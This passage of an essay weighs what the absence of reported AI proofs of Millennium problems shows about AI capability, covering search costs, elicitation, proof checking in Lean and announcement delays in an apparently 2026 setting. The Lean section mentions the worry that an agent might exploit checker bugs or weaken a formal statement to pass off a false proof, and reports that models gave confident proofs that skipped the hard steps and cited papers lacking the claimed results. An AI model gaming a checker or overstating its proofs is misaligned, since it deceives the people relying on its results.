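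Even 21% is probably too high. The Navier–Stokes agents made their breakthrough after they had the Euler proof and one another's best ideas, so the later tokens were more productive than the early ones. A search that stops after a quarter of the work may have much less than a quarter of the full search's chance of success.

Later results confirm that the lack of proofs on 5 September was a poor guide to what AI could do with these problems. OpenAI's model produced its argument for the existence of Yang–Mills theory only four days later. By the end of the month it had also made a large advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, proving that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been unable to rule out zeros in any strip of constant width inside the region where they might lie. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note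 that this proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and infer that it needed far more computing than the company's typical result.

The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a different company's model, and it depended on work that did not exist when OpenAI moved its agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes Alpöge's own timeline, which starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the generalised form of the hypothesis on 16 November. A longer search in September would have had to find that result or do without it. Failed searches therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same, because later attempts can use new theorems.

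### A search that began with a rumour

OpenAI says it started when it did because of the rumours and the sudden improvement in its model. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote of the rumoured success of Anthropic's models, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The rumours were wrong. Nobody had resolved a Millennium problem by 1 September, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had found a breakdown of the Euler equations with an outside force.

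Buckmaster gives a different account, as part of a wider dispute over credit. According to Scientific American, he claims that OpenAI apparently already had a team working on Navier–Stokes and turned its attention to the outside force after hearing about the pair's work. In both accounts, the biggest effort came after the rumour.

Without the rumour, OpenAI might still have tried the problems within a few weeks, since it had a new model to test. But it might have run a smaller search, and nobody outside the company would have known. Before September, anyone who took OpenAI's silence as a sign that its models had failed on the Millennium problems would have been assuming that the company had made a serious attempt, and there was no public evidence of one.

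Companies are reluctant to spend millions of dollars on a search they expect to fail, so a lack of reported solutions can also perpetuate itself. If years without a solution convince them that the problems are out of reach, they will not pay for a proper attempt, and no solutions will be reported whatever their models can do. In September a false report of success was enough to prompt a proper attempt. Willison compares this to computer security, where the mere rumour of a flaw in a program can now be enough for somebody to set agents looking for it and find it. The successes of September and November should have a similar effect, because they give every developer good reason to try the remaining problems. Another year without a reported solution to the Hodge conjecture would therefore be stronger evidence that models cannot solve it than the years before 2026 were.

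Some developers did make long attempts without any such prompt. *DeepMind and Navier Stokes*, a forum discussion started by Nguyễn (2025), concerns a report in the Spanish newspaper *El País* that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano had teamed up to solve Navier–Stokes. Nguyễn says they had already been working on it for three years. A reported attempt of that length was a much better reason to treat the lack of a solution as evidence than a general belief that somebody must be trying. Even so, it was evidence mainly about the methods they were using, and could not show what a model that OpenAI had not yet begun to train would do in four days.

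### "Take a real stab"

Researchers use the word "elicitation" for getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, computing power and repeated attempts. An experiment that Anthropic published on 10 August 2026 shows how much can depend on it.

Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude came up with and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and checked one another's arguments. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

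Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it made unexpected progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's non-obvious zeros lie on the line where the hypothesis places all of them. Claude raised this minimum to 67.2% by combining recent work on the spacing of the zeros with a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician checked the argument, and Claude and a third employee translated it into Lean.

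If Sumner had stopped after the first 650 ideas, he could have reported a long list of failures and wrongly concluded that the model had nothing new to contribute. Anthropic says that the encouragement seems to have helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism, which may have come from training text about the difficulty of open problems and the limits of AI. This is the circularity problem again, inside the model. People write that AI cannot solve such problems, a company trains a model on that text, and the model stops working on the problem early.

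This run was also not a thorough test of whether AI could prove the hypothesis. It used 31 million output tokens, less than a four-thousandth of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. Anthropic said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof. Alpöge had a proof just over three months later, after weeks of expert guidance and with new ideas to build on.

### What an attempt costs

Most successful attempts on open problems have cost far less than the Navier–Stokes search. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, the 31 million tokens in Anthropic's run would cost about $1,550. Around the start of August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, for less than $2,000 each at the prices of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

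These prices don't include failed attempts. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), later quoted a rumour that the company had tried about 500. If so, and if the failures cost as much as the successes, the attempts cost up to $1 million in total, or $100,000 per solution. This is only hearsay, but a reader who sees only the ten successes could easily believe that the model solves whatever it is given.

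OpenAI was more open in October, when it released results on 372 problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000, so it made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of those attempted. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

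The roughly 3,600 problems without a result are weak evidence of what the model cannot do. A mathematician who spent one afternoon on each of 4,000 open problems would also leave most of them unsolved, including some they could have solved with another week of work.

### What enthusiasts can add

At Astra's public price, $200 a month buys four million tokens. At that rate, paying for a run the size of Anthropic's would take nearly eight months, and paying for the Navier–Stokes search would take about 2,700 years. A flat-rate subscription may provide more tokens for the same money, but not enough to make up a difference that large.

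Many enthusiasts could afford to do what Sumner did, but they had no access to the unreleased models that produced his result and OpenAI's August and October results.

One objection is that many enthusiasts are already trying many different things. If 100,000 people each spent $65, they would together buy as many tokens as OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. Some would be experts with an unusual idea, and some would think of a prompt that no company had tried. The objection is fair for problems that a model can solve in one sitting, and there are evidently plenty of those. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz cites the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk, who notes that two public models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable, proved one of the ten August results in their ordinary chat interfaces after OpenAI had announced it. They proved that nonsofic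 groups exist, which are algebraic structures that rearrangements of finite sets cannot imitate, even approximately. Mowshowitz's explanation is that often the only barrier to a result is that nobody has asked the right question.

That explanation does not apply well to the Millennium problems, since everybody knows to ask about them. The people who repeated the August result also had the advantage of knowing that a model had solved the problem and which way the answer went.

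Having many people try helps less when a problem needs a long search. If 100,000 people each buy 1.3 million tokens, they make 100,000 short attempts, most of which start from the beginning. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, exchanged 2.7 million messages while they worked on Navier–Stokes, and the company's researchers kept passing on the best ideas.

Expert time can make up for some of the missing computing power. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked for months with Claude and Codex (the latter running mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol), and by 22 August they had a proof about the Euler equations that had passed a check in Lean. They got that close to a Millennium problem without 10,000 agents, but most people with a subscription don't have their expertise.

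Nobody seems to have counted how many people try famous problems with AI, or how much they spend. There are only scattered accounts by individuals. *200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting* (2026) reports on an enthusiast's project in which an AI agent did more than 200 rounds of research over six months without producing a proof. The organisers had forbidden the agent to claim progress, because models often produce confident but faulty proofs of famous theorems. The rule was a reasonable way to avoid embarrassment, but it was the opposite of Sumner's approach and may have made the agent less likely to pursue a promising idea.

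Public models may remain untested with $6.5 million of computing. Few enthusiasts could pay for that experiment, and a developer that could would usually prefer to use its stronger internal model, as OpenAI did in September.

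## Whether a correct proof would be recognised

A model can write a correct proof without anybody learning that it is correct. The person who asked for it may not be able to judge it. The experts who could judge it may never read it, because most claimed proofs of famous theorems are wrong and finding the mistake takes time.

### False proofs

In September 2018 Michael Atiyah, an 89-year-old British mathematician who had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, announced a simple proof of the Riemann hypothesis at a conference in Heidelberg. The proof depended on a "Todd function" from his unpublished paper about the fine-structure constant, a number that physicists measure in experiments. In a blog post about the talk that day, *Riemann hypothesis, the fine structure constant, and the Todd function*, John D. Cook remarked that anyone else claiming a simple proof would be dismissed as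 a crank.

People took Atiyah's claim seriously because of his reputation, but the longer paper soon leaked and did not hold up. One commenter on Cook's post was already worried by "the conspicuous silence from experts". This was a good argument from silence because everybody in the field had heard the claim, and an expert who found the proof convincing would have been delighted to say so.

Experts' silence about an unknown author's proof is much weaker evidence that it is wrong, because they have probably not read it. Cook had received many simple proofs of the hypothesis in the preceding few days and assumed that they all came from cranks. VICE noted in its report on Atiyah that, of the dozens of proposed solutions to the Millennium problems, one had turned out to be right. Suppose that one in 1,000 claims from unknown authors is correct and that an expert needs a day to find the error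 in each of the others. The expert would spend about four working years on wrong proofs for each correct one. Experts can sensibly refuse to read such claims, but they will then miss the correct one too.

The user of a model may give up on a correct proof even earlier. According to Anthropic, after Claude improved the bound on the zeta function's zeros in August, it recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Sumner could ask mathematicians he worked with, but a hobbyist with the same output would have had to persuade a stranger to read it.

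### The First Proof experiments

Correct proofs would be easier to pick out if models were confident only when they were right. Eleven mathematicians tested this, among other things, in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They chose ten questions that had come up in their own research and that they had already answered, with proofs of about five pages or less. They had never put the answers online, so a model could not look them up. On 5 February 2026 they published the questions, with the answers encrypted, and invited anybody to try them for a week.

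According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the organisers of the ten-question test found that public models wrote a confident proof for every question, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. OpenAI also entered, using internal models and feedback from human experts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six.

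Nobody formally graded the entries in that round. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check. The questions had short answers that the organisers already knew, so a long proof of an open problem could be much harder to judge.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. They gave ten new research questions to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs from university teams. These programs call public models and manage their work on each problem. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The four systems produced 39 solutions, one fewer than planned because of a technical fault.

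The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and sent each solution to at least two referees. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees could count a mathematical gap as minor only if they were sure a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the repair. They had to pass any correct and comprehensible proof, however badly written.

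Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that received a passing grade. For two more, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best single system solved six or seven problems, depending on how one treats borderline cases, and that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five.

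The figure of seven counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems solved it. Without referees, a user with four proofs of the same theorem would not know which of them, if any, was correct. In the referees' reports, Abouzaid and colleagues found that the solutions tended to treat routine steps in detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the claimed result. A reader who checked a few pages at random could easily find nothing wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of these solutions as a test set and lists 24 errors in them. Only three of the 16 have none.

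Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". The referees did it in two days of meetings, whereas reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more. Few people with a chatbot's proof of the Hodge conjecture could get such a panel to check it.

A cheaper option is to have models grade the proofs. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a system called Ansatz passes all ten second-round problems, but nine of the passes are proofs that a model accepted and the tenth is a partial result. These figures can't be compared with the referees' grades, because the model that checks a proof may miss the same gaps as the model that wrote it.

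Another option is to discourage systems from submitting bad proofs. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), in First Proof's third round, in October 2026, an incorrect solution could score below zero, while a blank page or a result the system admitted was partial scored zero for correctness. To do well under this rule, a system has to judge its own work as well as produce it, so its claims are worth an expert's time to check.

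### The Erdős problems in October 2025

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and the label "open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

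The report that an AI had solved open problems was false, and it was corrected quickly because the person best placed to check it happened to see it. But the episode also showed that people had failed to recognise correct proofs, which had been in the literature, in some cases for decades, while the standard list still counted the problems as open. This is very unlikely to happen with a Millennium problem, because many specialists are watching it. For the thousands of lesser problems on which people also test AI, the absence of a reported solution may mean only that nobody has searched the journals.

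### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had none of the qualities that usually help experts trust a proof. It consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it and would probably understand very little. Mathematicians nevertheless accepted it before referees at an ordinary journal would have started reading it.

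Anyone with a powerful enough computer could check the files. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recorded the times of his checks on 20 November, the day of the release, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His computers had compiled every file without an error by 16:43 Universal Time, and by about 18:17 they had run them all through Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each step. At 19:05 a second checker, which other programmers had written independently, also accepted the full proof. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) appeared at 20:00 with a caption saying that nobody had independently verified the claim.

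The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) bases the next day's certification on four criteria, all of which the proof met:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had tried it and obtained the same raw proof.
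3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid according to several checkers by different programmers, in different programming languages.

The third criterion matters because a file could call some trivial fact "RiemannHypothesis" and prove it correctly. A dishonest or careless author could also add the hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ruled out an added axiom in a separate check, reporting in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

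The fourth criterion guards against faults in the checkers. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) how AI models became very good at finding bugs in checkers during 2026, which led to a short burst of discoveries. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, but Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Using several independent checkers is still a good precaution, because a false proof would have to get past a different bug in each. One of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, Breitner's con-leche, comes with a formal proof of its own correctness.

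On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the proof that was about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that it passed every check the next day, including those by six kernels.

People were still far from understanding the proof. Rubinstein wrote a guide to it for human readers with the help of three companies' models, and by 22 November the guide ran to 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements but does not prove any of them outright. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before any of them could have explained why.

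### What people still have to read

Someone still has to read the formal statement and judge whether it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That was manageable here because the statements of all the main theorems take up only about twenty lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause.

Small details in those lines matter. Alpöge's release also covers the generalised hypothesis, which concerns relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. Some of these functions have a column of zeros with real part exactly 0. The generalised hypothesis is not about those zeros, so the formal statement must cover only zeros with real part greater than 0. With "at least 0" instead, the statement would be false and no correct proof of it could exist. A condition that excluded too many zeros would be more dangerous, because it would give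 a weaker theorem that might be much easier to prove and would still pass every check in Lean.

The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case for recognising a correct proof, since Mathlib already contained an agreed statement of it. There was no agreed statement for the existence of Yang–Mills theory, so the expert committee had to devise its own tests. Recognition is likely to be slower for such problems, including the mass gap.

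Lean still helps an unknown author a great deal, because a reader can judge a Lean file without asking who sent it. They can compare the theorem with Mathlib's, run the checkers and find out within a day or so whether it is worth their attention. An amateur may also be able to translate a proof into Lean. OpenAI did this for its Navier–Stokes proof with GPT-6 Astra, which is weaker than the internal model that found the proof.

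In the half-hearted search described earlier, the absence of a report lowered a 20% belief in capability to 16%, assuming a 95% chance that a correct proof would be recognised. If an enthusiast with a proof in ordinary prose has only a 30% chance of getting anyone to confirm it, the probability of a report falls from 0.228 to 0.072, and the absence of one lowers the belief only to 19%. Before 2026, the lack of a recognised proof from enthusiasts was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody was reading most of what they produced. Now that a model can help them turn a correct proof into Lean, that lack is due more to the models' failures and less to the experts' shortage of time than it was before.

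### With or without a force

Even when everybody agrees that a proof is correct, they may disagree about whether it solves the problem. The official Navier–Stokes problem consists of four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. According to statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always keeps moving smoothly. A concerns unlimited space, and B concerns a space that repeats in every direction, like a wallpaper pattern. According to C and D, which concern the same two kinds of space, the motion breaks down for some smooth starting motion and smooth force. OpenAI proved C and D.

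A and C could both have been true, if fluids broke down only when an external force acted on them. So after 8 September the official problem was settled, but nobody knew whether a fluid could break down without such a force. Scientific American wrote, "The Clay problem, as written, is solved." It added that many experts imagine the problem without a force, and that it was unclear whether anyone could extend the proof to that case. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, wrongly told its readers that the prize specifies the unforced version. A reader who believed it would have thought that the Millennium problem was still open.

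The claim "no AI can solve the official Navier–Stokes problem" was therefore refuted in public on 8 September, while "no AI can settle whether an unforced fluid breaks down" stood for another ten weeks, until Alpöge and Buckmaster announced their result. Their proof would also have satisfied the official wording, since a force of zero is smooth. Anyone who infers inability from the absence of a reported solution needs to fix the exact statement in advance. Otherwise they can protect the conclusion by deciding, after each solution, that the real problem was harder.

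### The Clay Institute's decisions

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize for either proof, and it could not have done so yet because its rules require a two-year wait after publication. A proof published in a journal in December 2026 could not win before December 2028. The rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022) also require that mathematicians worldwide generally accept the result, which the institute judges at its sole discretion. The institute does not accept direct submissions, so an amateur cannot get a verdict by writing to it. It also does not have to explain its decisions to people whose solutions it evaluates, so even a refusal might not reveal whether a proof contained a mistake.

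The Clay Mathematics Institute has been warm but careful in public. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) had used the similarly cautious phrase "may finally have been resolved" the day before. On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute still referred to "claims" about Navier–Stokes. The same statement described the Riemann announcement as one of a proof "found and formally verified".

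The institute acknowledges that it wrote the rules when formal verification was far less developed, but maintains that their principles remain valid because they concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The Clay Mathematics Institute's older *Navier-Stokes Equation* likewise explains that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". A check in Lean provides the certitude, but Rubinstein's thirteen unproved statements give an idea of how much understanding was still missing two days after the Riemann announcement.

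This is a reasonable standard for a prize that exists to advance mathematics, but the wrong one for judging what AI can do. A model that has produced a correct proof was able to produce one, whether or not any human ever understands it. Somebody who waited for the institute's award would have counted the Poincaré conjecture as unsolved until 2010, more than seven years after Perelman began posting the proof. They would also have been misled in November 2026. According to the Japanese site 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題（1問100万ドルがかかった、数学の7つの難問）とは？* (2026), which checked the institute's list on 21 November, the Riemann hypothesis was still under "Unsolved" on the day the Lean community certified the proof.

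## Whether a solution would be announced, and how soon

People who have a checked proof must still decide whether and when to publish it. For the strongest models, a few companies and their staff make that decision. In 2026, they took between three days and nearly seven weeks to make it.

### Reasons to announce

Whoever publishes first usually gets the credit. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been first to prove that a fluid without viscosity can break down under a smooth outside force (the forced Euler result), but it claimed credit for the Navier–Stokes result. A company that waits to publish risks losing credit to a rival with a similar model.

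Companies also want to impress investors and job applicants, who can't easily judge most claims about a model's intelligence but can understand that it solved a problem no human could. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that by September AI companies had been fixated on mathematics for over a year, because its objective answers suit their aim of building superhuman intelligence. OpenAI gave a more public-spirited reason, saying it was important to tell the world how fast AI was progressing.

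The best evidence of these motives is that companies announce even small successes. In August, Anthropic published Claude's improved bound on the zeros of the zeta function and described it as an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude could not do. A company that publicises a by-product of a failed attempt would need a specific reason not to announce a full solution.

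Individuals have their own motives for announcing a result. Alpöge had regarded the Riemann hypothesis as sacred since childhood. He took sole responsibility for the timing of his announcement, writing that he "just could not live" if he "waited even longer".

### Reasons to wait

Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof of the forced Euler result passed a check in Lean on 22 August, but they did not publish it then because the text the models had written was almost unreadable. Buckmaster felt strongly that people should first see a normal mathematical argument, not a computer certificate. The pair worked around the clock to understand and rewrite the proof, and would have liked several more weeks. When they published early, Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop", Quanta Magazine reports.

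They also believed they could prove breakdown for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, but they held that result back because its Lean verification was still running.

Competition can also lead researchers to delay announcing a result. The pair were quietly using the same method on the full Navier–Stokes problem, and publishing the Euler proof would have shown everyone a promising route to it. Their worry was reasonable, since a rumour was enough to start OpenAI searching.

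*AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed an open letter criticising AI laboratories for putting competitive speed ahead of checking, giving credit and passing on understanding. If the laboratories respond by holding proofs for longer, the absence of an announcement will be weaker evidence that no model has solved a problem in recent weeks.

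An employee may also need permission to announce a solution. Alpöge finished his proof late on Sunday 15 November and messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, eventually asking whether he could announce it. He writes that "there was a constraint to respect" and that he asked about "progressively more bizarre ideas", presumably for getting round it. He does not explain the constraint, saying only that the timing was horrible and that the obvious cynical view of it is false. Some of the delay therefore had nothing to do with mathematics, and outsiders cannot tell how long a more patient employee would have waited.

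This time Alpöge released only the Lean code, because a written version of the argument had run to more than 250,000 pages. Other mathematicians could check the proof at once, and he could explain it later. If more people do this, the wish for a readable paper will delay fewer announcements.

### How long the delays were

The reporting lag is the time between finding a solution and announcing it. The table gives the lag for three AI solutions to all or part of a Millennium problem, and for the forced Euler result. All dates are in 2026.

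| Result | Found | Checked | Announced | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Euler | 15 August | 22 August, in Lean | 7 September | 23 days |
| Navier–Stokes | 5 September | 6 September, in Lean | 8 September | 3 days |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 9 September | By 26 October, by an expert committee | 26 October | 47 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | 15 November | By 20 November, in Lean | 20 November | 5 days |

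Of these four proofs, two were public within a week and three within a month. A reader who has heard of no proof can therefore be fairly confident that nobody had one two months ago, but can infer little about the past week.

Four cases is a small sample, and the table probably understates the lags because it cannot include proofs that have not yet been announced. Suppose companies announced half of their proofs after five days and the other half after 100 days. A table drawn up a month after the first proof would contain only five-day lags, although the true average would be 52.5 days. The earliest proof in the real table dates from 15 August, so on 5 December no lag in it could have been longer than 112 days.

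Competition also shortened two of the lags. Buckmaster and Alpöge brought their announcement forward because of a leak, and OpenAI believed the pair had a Navier–Stokes proof of their own. A company that thought it had no rivals might take much longer to announce a solution.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Scientific American reports that Buckmaster posted the forced Euler result at 11:58 p.m. Eastern time on Monday 7 September, along with a statement about his dealings with OpenAI. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours later. The two sides disagree about what happened in the preceding week, more about what OpenAI knew than about the dates.

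On 3 September, two days after the rumour prompted OpenAI to start searching, Buckmaster emailed a prominent mathematician at the company. He said that the work was a personal collaboration, not an Anthropic project, and that the pair would post it shortly, but he did not name the problem. The mathematician replied the same day, asked for details to avoid competing, and offered computing power. Buckmaster suggested talking the following week.

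They talked on Sunday 6 September instead, at OpenAI's request. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, joined the calls. OpenAI says it still believed from the rumour that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and that it learned their result was about Euler only after offering to release the results at the same time and recognise their priority in a joint announcement. Buckmaster describes two other proposals. In one, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. In the other, he would write a paper without Alpöge, presenting the Navier–Stokes result and crediting OpenAI's model. He declined both and said he would go public if OpenAI went ahead as proposed.

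They also disagree about whether the pair's work influenced OpenAI's. Buckmaster finds OpenAI's turn to the outside force suspicious because few other people were studying it, but he writes that he does not know whether OpenAI used the pair's data and is not accusing anyone. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before it was public. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Scientific American reports that Bubeck said at a press briefing on 8 September, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models."

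The dispute about influence doesn't affect the dates in the table. By both accounts, the delay depended on negotiation as well as mathematics. If Buckmaster had agreed to write the Navier–Stokes paper, the proof would probably have become public later than 8 September.

The dispute may also affect future delays. Axios raised the question of whether researchers can safely trust a company's tools with unpublished discoveries. Mathematicians who decide they can't may publish sooner to protect their priority, which would shorten the delay before an announcement, or may tell fewer people what they are doing, which would make leaks rarer.

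### Rumours

While OpenAI was acting on the false rumour of two solved Millennium problems, Buckmaster heard a different version, in which Anthropic had solved a major open problem. He heard it from a colleague at New York University, who had heard it from an analyst in Britain, who had heard it from someone else. The collaboration had no official connection with Anthropic, but Alpöge worked there, and people apparently mistook his project for the company's. The rumour got the problem, the number of problems and the institution wrong, but Alpöge had recently used AI to do something remarkable in mathematics.

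Rumours like this are poor evidence about details but can be good evidence that something has happened. They matter most in the weeks before a company would be expected to announce. Suppose a well-connected mathematician thinks there is a 10% chance that some company has found a proof of the Hodge conjecture in the past fortnight. She has a 50% chance of having heard a rumour by now if there is a proof, and a 10% chance of having heard a false one if there isn't. Hearing a rumour should raise her estimate from 10% to about 36%, and hearing none should lower it to about 6%. The newspaper reader from the earlier example would probably not hear a rumour in either case, so that reader could infer almost nothing from not hearing one.

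News of a solution does not always leak widely before it is announced. Between 15 and 20 November, Amodei, others in Anthropic's leadership and a few mathematicians knew about the Riemann proof. Yet Mowshowitz reports that just before the announcement, users of the forecasting site Metaculus still expected a resolution in about 2035. Many of them do not update their forecasts often, as Mowshowitz points out, so some may have changed their minds without the site showing it. Still, the 2035 forecast does not suggest that they had heard about the proof.

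A question about whether a problem will soon be solved can also be a clue that it already has been. Mowshowitz describes a forecast, posted by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in which Claude gave an effort of this kind a 0.05% chance of working within 40 days and dismissed anything above 0.5% as "badly miscalibrated". When Claude later reviewed its errors, it said the biggest was failing to treat the question itself as evidence that the proof might already exist. People rarely ask about a 40-day window for a problem that has been open since 1859 unless something has prompted them.

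Betting prices can combine rumours with public news, which makes them hard to interpret. After the Riemann announcement, the price of a bet that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 implied a chance of more than 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. A trader who had heard about a secret proof would have pushed the price up, but so would one who had only read about Riemann. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, although he thinks the earlier price was too low.

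### Three old secrets

So far, the people with a proof have wanted to publish it eventually. An organisation that wants to keep its discoveries secret can do so for decades.

In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. This is the idea behind public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. Ellis had no practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found another in 1974. GCHQ published neither. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method equivalent to Williamson's in 1976, and in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman came up with essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ revealed its work only in December 1997, 24 years after Cocks's discovery.

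An academic who searched the journals in 1975 and concluded that nobody had a working method of public-key encryption would have been wrong, because GCHQ had one. GCHQ would have published nothing whether or not it had a method, so its silence had a likelihood ratio of 1.

By 1974, IBM researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking a cipher by studying how changes to the input alter the output. They designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard to resist it. After discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), they agreed not to reveal the technique, which worked against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it in 1990. They found that the standard was surprisingly resistant, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed that this was deliberate.

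Meanwhile, people outside IBM knew that the company would not explain how it had chosen certain tables inside the cipher, and some suspected that the NSA had used them to plant a weakness. The designers were actually hiding a strength, which shows that people can correctly infer from silence that there is a secret and still be wrong about what it is.

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov correctly inferred from a lack of publications that other countries were doing secret research. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, he visited the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their governments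 had made the subject secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so. American physicists had begun withholding such papers in 1940. Soviet leaders also had reports from spies, so Flyorov's letter was not the only reason they restarted work on uranium later in 1942.

Flyorov could treat missing papers as evidence because physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission within a year of its discovery, and he would have expected more if the work had remained open. Suppose, using invented figures, that he initially put the probability of a secret bomb project at 10%. If such a project had a 90% chance of stopping publication, and ordinary research had only a 2% chance of producing the same gap, the likelihood ratio is 45 and his probability should rise to 83%. But the war had moved many physicists from their usual research to radar and other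 military projects. If this gave a 30% chance of a gap without any bomb project, the ratio is only 3 and his probability should rise to 25%.

The nearest equivalent in AI would be a company that regularly published results in one field, then stopped, while its models kept improving and it still published in other fields. Nobody has published a series of AI proofs about the Hodge conjecture, so silence about it is not this kind of clue.

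### Earl Warren's argument

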